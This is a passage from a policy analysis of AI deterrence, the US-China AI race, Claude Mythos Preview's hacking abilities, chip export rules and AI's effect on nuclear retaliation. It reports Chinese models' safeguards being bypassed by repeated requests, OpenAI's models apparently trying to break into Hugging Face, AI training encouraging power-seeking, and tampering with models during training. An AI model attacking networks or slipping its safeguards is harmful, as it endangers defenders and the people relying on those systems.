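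In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja name an intelligence recursion as the activity that would clearly justify sabotage. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". If a rival still misunderstood the limits, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

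The power grid is not a very good comparison, because everyone would know if it had gone down, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI gradually. If AI systems propose and run every experiment but an engineer approves each one after a few seconds' thought, the research is not fully autonomous but may be nearly as fast. Delaney calls the limit fuzzy for this reason, although he agrees that a vague threat can still deter, as NATO's vagueness about when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft probably does.

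The speed of a recursion matters as much as its definition, because MAIM suits a recursion that is fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough to interrupt. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. States would then have to choose an earlier limit, at which the evidence of danger would be weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give states time to respond. Delaney points out that if progress is slow enough, rivals keep up and nobody gains the advantage that would justify sabotage.

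### Whether states would carry out the threat

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think a country threatened with sabotage could deter even a cyberattack. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China would risk nuclear war if it sabotaged an American project.

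Hendrycks and Khoja rely on much the same American threat to show that a vague warning can protect the power grid. If it can, a vague warning may also protect data centres, which would make the sabotage that MAIM requires less likely. They could reply that a state facing permanent domination would accept risks it would not take to cause a blackout. That depends on whether the state's leaders believe such domination is imminent.

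Delaney breaks the argument down into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as the state threatening sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. And if it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

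0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly uncertainty compounds. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 50%.

China's leaders might fail to see the danger, expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, or fear retaliation. American officials might assume that China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. But Delaney thinks that most governments would run large risks to preserve their sovereignty, and that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. The United States might find it easier to give way if China limited its own AI in return, or if American leaders could say they were slowing down for safety.

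Hendrycks and Khoja stress that states can start small. Intelligence agencies and cyber forces already prepare to spy on and disrupt their rivals' technology, and need little persuasion to do it. Opinions about what is legitimate can also change. Many people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd. But the most believable threats may be the least effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have had much impact, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. They wrote in July 2025, before the more capable hacking models of 2026, so mild sabotage may now achieve more than they thought. If it still cannot stop a determined developer, deterrence depends on the threat of missile strikes, which is much harder to believe.

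### Whether the leader would race anyway

Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, pointed out that a state which gives up its superintelligence project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has sabotaged, because either way it has no project. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason not to try.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose a project costs the state 100 and success would be worth 1,000. If sabotage stops the project 80% of the time, the expected value of trying is 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100, and the state goes ahead. At 90% the state breaks even, so only a higher rate would deter it. If success were worth 10,000, sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time. The threat is more effective if sabotage also causes other losses, such as destroying chips that a company needs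 for its ordinary business.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, takes this reasoning further in discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. It claims that the United States and China are in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is dangerous but each fears the other's victory more. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, while only the winner would gain supremacy, so a state that holds back is no safer unless its rival does too.

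Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would push the state away from a full recursion and towards slower methods. It would also have to spend money on defences instead of research. If it rejected inspections and fortified its sites despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know what it intended and could justify harsher action. They doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected this response. Much of this reply is a case for slowing a rival down, which is more modest than the original claim that no power would dare to try for dominance.

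The Lowy Institute's conclusion also depends on how much a state gains by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, begin with the usual version of the problem. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the value of a race between both sides to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not achieve dominance after all. The payoffs to a state are then as follows:

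| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State does not race | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Racing is now much less attractive, but on these figures it is still never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends heavily on the further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A believable threat of sabotage could give states another reason not to race. If the threat reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, a state that trusted its rival not to race would do better not to race either. A state that expected its rival to race could still prefer to race, so deterrence would work best between states that already trusted each other somewhat.

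### Whether deterrence makes misaligned AI less likely

MAIM could also reduce the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The clearest benefit is that if states delay their most ambitious projects, researchers have more time to find ways to make AI systems reliable, and governments more time to prepare. MAIM might also discourage the most dangerous kind of research, because Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to apply above all to recursion, where human oversight would be weakest.

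Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could also make AI systems more dangerous. States may want systems that work against their rivals, watch them and stop them from getting ahead. Training for such conflicts could encourage systems to seek power, one of the tendencies safety researchers fear most. But states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

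They are more confident that any delay would be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until a developer could surpass today's best models without a huge data centre. The value of the delay therefore depends on how people use it. If safety research made little progress in the meantime, states would face the same dangers later, and the projects would be harder to find and stop.

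### What sabotage can do once the rival has the system

MAIM is a plan for interrupting an AI project. Once the rival has a working system, the plan's chances of success change and depend on whether the aim is to stop further training, reduce the number of copies running, or deter the rival from using the system it already has.

The threat to stop further training would remain the most effective one against a rival that already has advanced AI. The rival would still need many chips to train a better model, and other states could still interfere with that work. Stopping training wouldn't remove the existing model, but that may matter less if the main fear is of its successor. Recursive self-improvement starting from the existing model would also need many chips, both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments.

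Sabotage could also temporarily reduce the number of copies. If a strike left a rival with a tenth of its running copies, a recursion that would have taken six months might take five years, assuming research speed is proportional to the number of copies. The delay would probably be shorter, because a large group of researchers duplicates some of its work and the surviving copies could concentrate on the best ideas. The rival would also be replacing its chips in the meantime, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

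Threatening sabotage is a poor way to deter a state from using an AI system it already has. If the system can mount a damaging cyberattack, the state can launch one before anyone disables its data centres. A potential victim can threaten to destroy the data centres after an attack, but that is ordinary deterrence by punishment, which requires the victim to know who attacked and to keep the means to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja could set those requirements aside because MAIM acts before a state has a dangerous system. Once a state has one, the requirements matter again, and so do Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about meeting them. For example, an advanced AI system might imitate another country's code and methods, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish.

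A rival with superior AI might also be able to protect itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project could use so many AI systems to find and repair flaws in its software that even a powerful state could not break in. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Mazarr argues that whichever side reaches superintelligence first could prevent the other from attacking at all. Delaney expects a state with a large lead to be able to interfere with its rivals' AI projects.

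Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is mainly about timing. They expect a recursion to last for months or years and defences to be slow and expensive to build, so rivals should be able to act before the leader is safe. This is a reasonable answer for a project that rivals discover in time, but it doesn't cover what they could do if they discovered it too late. On Hendrycks and Khoja's own premise, rivals could probably do little by then, because a system that could disable a rival's nuclear forces could presumably protect a few data centres.

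Fear of sabotage and of nuclear retaliation might still restrain such a state. Delaney suggests that a rival could tamper with a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to trust it with military tasks. That doubt could last long after training ended. Delaney also thinks that nuclear deterrence would probably survive an early superintelligence. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every weapon would probably leave dozens working. If so, the weaker state's protection would come mainly from its nuclear weapons, and sabotage would add little, if anything.

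The leader could probably use AI that repairs software to block cyberattacks well before it could stop a missile, so the mildest forms of sabotage would fail first. But Hendrycks and Khoja rely on those milder steps to send warnings and leave time for talks. A state that expected them to stop working would have reason to use them early, when it would know least about the rival's project and be most likely to attack a harmless one.

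### RAND's alternatives of 2026

Two RAND proposals published in 2026 are meant to avoid this pressure to act early. Under Mazarr's, called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep its AI capabilities close to the other's, and make its society harder to disrupt, for example by protecting infrastructure and preparing to operate with damaged systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Neither proposal depends on keeping the rival from acquiring advanced AI, so both could continue after the rival had it.

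Mazarr thinks states can rely on resilience because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant AI system would need time to test a scientific discovery or manufacture a weapon, so he thinks no single moment would give one state complete control. If he is wrong and recursive self-improvement produces a sudden leap, a promise not to attack could leave the slower state defenceless. He admits that leaders might come to fear such a leap whether or not it was likely, but when he wrote, he saw little sign that American or Chinese officials thought this way.

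The RAND proposals and MAIM also conflict over data centres. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and fortify them, because the Cold War did not become a direct war when neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to stay visible and vulnerable, and treat heavy fortification as evidence of a bid for dominance. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, China could treat American precautions against an attack as a reason to attack.

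## Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese models that followed it

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the public. In June and July two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, released models with some of the same abilities. China therefore faced a rival with this capability first, but within months American officials had to consider how to live with a Chinese equivalent.

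### What Mythos Preview could do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its short exercises, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of these, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

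AISI's longer exercises test whether a model can combine many such skills. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Mythos Preview failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. A newer version that AISI tested in May finished the company network in 6 of 10 runs and the industrial system in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

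Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say how it would do against good defences.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks. GPT-5.5's results make Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but they also suggest that other developers could reach the same level.

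Anthropic gave only a chosen group access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese analyst Li (2026) lists the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google among those given access in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software before others had such a model. However, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to the model.

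### How close the Chinese models came

In June Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that security researchers said the model could match the latest American models at finding security bugs, though not at some other tasks. OODA Loop's summary gives no test or score to support the claim. Finding a bug is also easier than turning it into a working attack. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, so matching it at that task may not mean much.

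AISI's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, makes a more careful comparison. It measures a model's lag by finding the most recent leading closed model it equals and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

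Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their findings, which appear below with the earlier results for "The Last Ones".

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
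| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Leading US models in the July comparison | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 did slightly better on average than Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so its lag on this exercise fits AISI's estimate. The two institutes also tested how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. A Chinese model could therefore be a few months behind at working through a weakly defended network and considerably further behind at the hardest kind of attack.

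The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may explain this. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a rival training on its models' answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. Distillation would therefore fit the results, but they do not prove the accusation, since a Chinese developer might have trained less on exploits. In October China's commerce ministry rejected American sanctions over the "so-called" theft of trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

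Estimates of the gap in general ability vary even more. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking exercises. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, put the lag at about seven months, possibly slightly more, in the Financial Times' *China’s own Mythos is coming*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said six to nine months. Graylin, who led technology businesses in China for American companies, thought the gap had shrunk to two or three months. According to Axios, Stanford's AI Index found that Chinese models had largely closed the gap.

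Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. CAISI combined many benchmarks, while Graylin also pointed to prices and to how many people used Chinese models. Public tests don't cover models that developers keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Americans would be foolish to assume China had no better models in secret.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to when China will match a particular model. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would equal it between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Zhipu's co-founder expected a Chinese equivalent by the end of the year, and Anthropic's founder expected one within six to twelve months. By July the best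 American models had moved well beyond the version Anthropic announced in April.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, because every request goes through its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines and share copies, and the company permanently loses these controls. Beijing could order Zhipu to take GLM-5.2 off its website, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

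Users can often remove a published model's safeguards, but they had little need to with the Chinese models. AISI got around DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. The models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

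China's intelligence services could presumably use a Chinese model whether or not its developer published it. Publication matters mainly because it gives the same capability to criminals and smaller states, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind. It also helps defenders: when OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to fight them off.

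China may not publish its most capable hacking models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. One gave a 65% chance that ministries and trusted companies would get the model first, while another thought it most likely that the state would keep it secret. However, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out without visible scrutiny, which suggests that the state may not restrict such models. Secrecy would keep the model from criminals, but it would also prevent foreign institutes from testing it, making the gap between American and Chinese models much harder to measure.

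### What to do with a lead of a few months

McGuire proposed that the United States lengthen its lead over China by stopping all exports of AI chips there and cutting off Chinese access to rented chips, American models and the machines that make advanced chips. He thought this could extend the lead from seven months to 18 or more, giving banks, hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems. He argued that Chinese companies depended so much on American technology that they would be years behind without it.

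Graylin concluded almost the opposite. By his figures, the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States tightened its controls, and the controls pushed China to develop its own chips. Neither argument is conclusive, because the gap might have closed faster without controls. Graylin conceded that some controls could give time to strengthen defences in a conflict, so he and McGuire disagree mostly about whether a long lead is possible and about the downsides of pursuing one.

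Pursuing a lead could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in May, warns that China has more reason to attempt sabotage the further behind it believes it is. The essay proposes that the United States use its temporary advantage to establish rules that would still suit it once China caught up. Neither side would attack the other's civilian infrastructure. When a model crossed an agreed level of capability, a "defensive catch-up period" would give defenders time to prepare. China would accept the same restraint if its models moved ahead.

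A catch-up period requires the two governments to agree on a test, and the measured gap depends on which one they choose. In AISI's results, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on one kind of exercise and almost seven on another. The period would also give whoever already had the model a chance to attack. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, Chinese ministries use their early access to repair their own systems while the intelligence service looks for ways into foreign ones. Beijing had reason to suspect Washington of doing the same in April, when American agencies had access to Mythos Preview and Chinese agencies did not.

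According to the essay, China is unlikely to discuss serious limits until it has comparable models. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that rough equality should make both sides more willing to stop racing. They compared the race to a footrace in which the winner gets a fortune and the loser gets a bullet. Someone with a huge head start might run, but two people on the same starting line should call it off.

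The argument depends on how each state values the outcomes. Suppose that a state values dominance at 100, domination by its rival at −300, and the present balance at 0. The value of racing is then:

With a 90% chance of winning: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60

With a 50% chance of winning: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100

The state would race in the first case and prefer a truce in the second. Goldstein and Salib accept that a growing lead may become increasingly valuable, but they say small gains near a tie would then be worth the least. They suggest a joint laboratory that would give both countries the best systems at about the same time.

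They were writing about DeepSeek's R1, a year before Mythos Preview. Their reasoning applies well to 2026 if Graylin is right about the gap. An American official who believes the US leads by seven months, and hopes to extend that to 18, would be less interested in a truce. While behind, China would have more to gain from a truce but less to offer in return.

Li, who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, saw the restricted release of Mythos as containment. In Li's view, Anthropic had created an "exclusive AI club" that preserved American leadership and left most countries out. Li thought China should respond by becoming independent in models, chips and technical standards. Anthropic's fear of misuse was a good reason for the restriction, but Li's description of its effect on China is also fair. If Chinese officials share Li's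 view, they will probably see further restrictions as confirmation.

### The chip rule of November 2026

In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The following month it turned to Chinese companies' use of rented computing power. American rules already kept those companies from buying the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

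On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, released a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

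Data centres that already exceeded the limit had 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule covers rented chips that a third party uses to train models for Chinese companies. Officials will consider each application separately, so the rule is not an absolute ban. It may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover the sale of computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

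The limit would hinder training a large model much more than running an existing one. If each copy runs on 8 chips, 750 chips can run about 94 copies, which is plenty for an attack on a single company. A Chinese developer could also run its models on chips in China.

Beijing objected the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the timing was awkward because the two presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen and their officials were expected to begin talks on AI safety. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese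 academic Chen Hong blamed the rule on American domestic politics and rivalry between government departments.

### Reversal, acceptance and delay

The November rule came closest to reversing China's gains, because it could deprive Chinese companies of rented chips they were already using. But it affected only their compute, so Zhipu and Moonshot kept their weights and engineers and could continue to train on chips in China. The rule may delay a better Chinese model and limit how many copies of it run, but it cannot remove the hacking ability that Chinese models already have.

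Anthropic's restricted release also gave defenders time, as a catch-up period would, but the value of that time depends on how they use it. On AISI's figures, they had only four to seven months before a new hacking capability might become available without safeguards. McGuire would add about 11 months to his own estimate of seven, but the delay would achieve very little if hospitals and power companies did not repair their systems. He also acknowledged that they would have to keep updating their defences as new models came out.

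Repairing software and agreeing to spare civilian infrastructure are forms of acceptance. Both would still be useful once China had a model as good as Mythos, and an agreement on restraint might be easier to reach then. Most proposals from 2026 combine acceptance with delay. McGuire, who wanted the strictest controls, also wanted the United States to talk to China about safety. He cited a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

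### Deterring cyberattacks by making them fail

Governments find it hard to deter cyberattacks by threatening to retaliate. A victim may not notice an intrusion for months, and then has to work out who was behind it. Published models make this harder because criminals and Chinese intelligence officers could run identical copies of Kimi K3, so evidence that an attacker used it would not identify the attacker. A spy can also use the same access to copy files or to destroy them. States spy on each other's networks all the time, so nobody would believe a government that threatened war over every intrusion.

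It is also hard to make a threat of retaliation in kind credible. A state can parade its missiles without weakening them, but if it reveals the secret software flaw that its cyberattack depends on, the rival can repair the flaw. The state therefore has to keep its threat vague and hope the rival believes it. This may be enough to deter another government from a very destructive attack. Graylin thinks that states still fear reprisals and escalation, but that hackers and terrorists do not.

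Deterrence by denial is more promising because it works against any attacker, known or unknown. AISI's 32-step network gives a rough idea of what it requires. If all the steps were equally difficult and independent of each other, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 would mean that it completed each step about 96% of the time. Suppose that better security reduced this to 90%:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

0.90³² ≈ 0.03

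Modestly better defenses at every step would reduce the chance of completing an attack from 30% to about 3%. But an attacker who tried 20 times would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and the 20 attempts would cost $920 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run. The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so a defender may gain more by strengthening defenses at a few of them.

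Defenders therefore need to notice failed attempts and shut the intruder out before the next one. AISI's exercises didn't test this, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says AISI is building harder ones with active defences. Defenders also have to patch flaws before attackers can use them, and keep essential services running when an attack succeeds. AISI recommends regular updates, strict access controls and thorough activity logs, which are ordinary measures that many organisations neglect.

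Denial need not alarm a rival as missile defences can. When an American company repairs a program used worldwide, it protects Chinese users too. Such repairs do not protect software that only China uses, and *Before parity* suggests that China's effort to replace foreign programs may have made it more vulnerable. The essay proposes that, in return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to check the code of selected Chinese companies, with a limit on how much the model may process. Both sides would take a risk, since the Chinese companies would show their weaknesses to Americans and the United States would help close routes that its own intelligence agencies might want to use.

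## Whether a rival's AI could weaken nuclear retaliation

The case for accepting a rival's AI, like Robert Johnson's case for tolerating the Chinese bomb, depends on keeping the power to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state would lose that power if the rival could destroy all the state's weapons in one strike, block its launch orders, or shoot down the missiles it fired back.

By 2025, specialists had not settled whether AI could weaken nuclear retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collected papers on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people access to destructive weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* and an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official,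 said they expect retaliation to remain possible unless AI advances much faster than other states can respond. Pimpale (2026) is less confident, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s a state with a large AI lead could build satellites, drones and interceptors so cheaply that a disarming strike would become realistic.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

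Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Navies also have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. AI could help by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake. Pimpale would add satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which he says could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface.

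Radar shows a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and lasers need clear weather. Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so his plan relies on underwater drones to follow it. Winter-Levy points out that most such drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances. The submarine's owner could also sabotage sensors near its own coast, jam them, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

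However, submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet force, but the Soviet Union was slow to fix the weakness.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model to recognise them.

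Faster analysis matters because a launcher keeps moving. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives an hour after a satellite spots the launcher. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI cuts the delay to 20 minutes, the area shrinks to about 1,260 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it.

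The defender can reverse much of this gain cheaply. If a launcher drives twice as fast, the area the attacker must search becomes four times as large. Decoy trucks and netting over roads also add to the attacker's work, and neither requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could preserve deterrence by making military deception more effective.

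### Why a few survivors matter

Suppose that a state has 10 submarines at sea, and that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others:

Chance of destroying all 10: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Chance that at least one survives: 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of a state's 10 missile submarines, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one survived. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one survivor could inflict a catastrophe. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 10, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one. It would also have to destroy the state's land-based missiles and bombers at the same moment.

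If the submarines share a weakness, the calculation overstates the chance that at least one survives. Suppose the attacker's only method is to break into the navy's command network, which would reveal every submarine's position, and that the break-in works 90% of the time. Each submarine still has a 10% chance of surviving, but they all survive or sink together, so the chance that at least one survives is also only 10%.

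In a less extreme case, the break-in has a 50% chance of exposing all the submarines, and if it fails, the attacker can still destroy each one 80% of the time by other means. The average success rate is again 90%:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Chance that at least one survives: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

More submarines would give little protection against such a breach. Separate communication systems, or captains who do not report their positions, would help more. But an attacker that relies on one method takes a greater risk, because if the break-in fails, it faces all 10 submarines. It cannot rehearse the attack, so it would be risking its cities on an untested estimate.

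Strategists disagree about whether destroying most of a rival's weapons is worth anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think it is not, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could make an American threat to escalate more believable even if it never made a perfect strike possible. It could also frighten China or Russia well before their ability to retaliate was in real doubt.

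### Penetrating command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, command posts and radio links that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. The American network has more than 150 systems. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI would not make them easier to destroy.

Hacking is harder to assess. An attacker could try to blind the warning systems or delay a launch order while it hunted for submarines and trucks. Claude Mythos Preview and its successors make this more plausible, though nuclear networks are probably among the best defended anywhere. Pimpale thinks an outright break-in is unlikely, but he expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse the warning systems or reduce confidence in them.

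An attacker would probably need to keep its access to the victim's secret network for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion and interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would also have to practise on a model of the network, which it would only partly understand. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

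A government that fears for its command network may let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, or rely on machines to do it. These arrangements make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of accidents. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz found that people may consider a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less power to change course.

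### Improving missile defence

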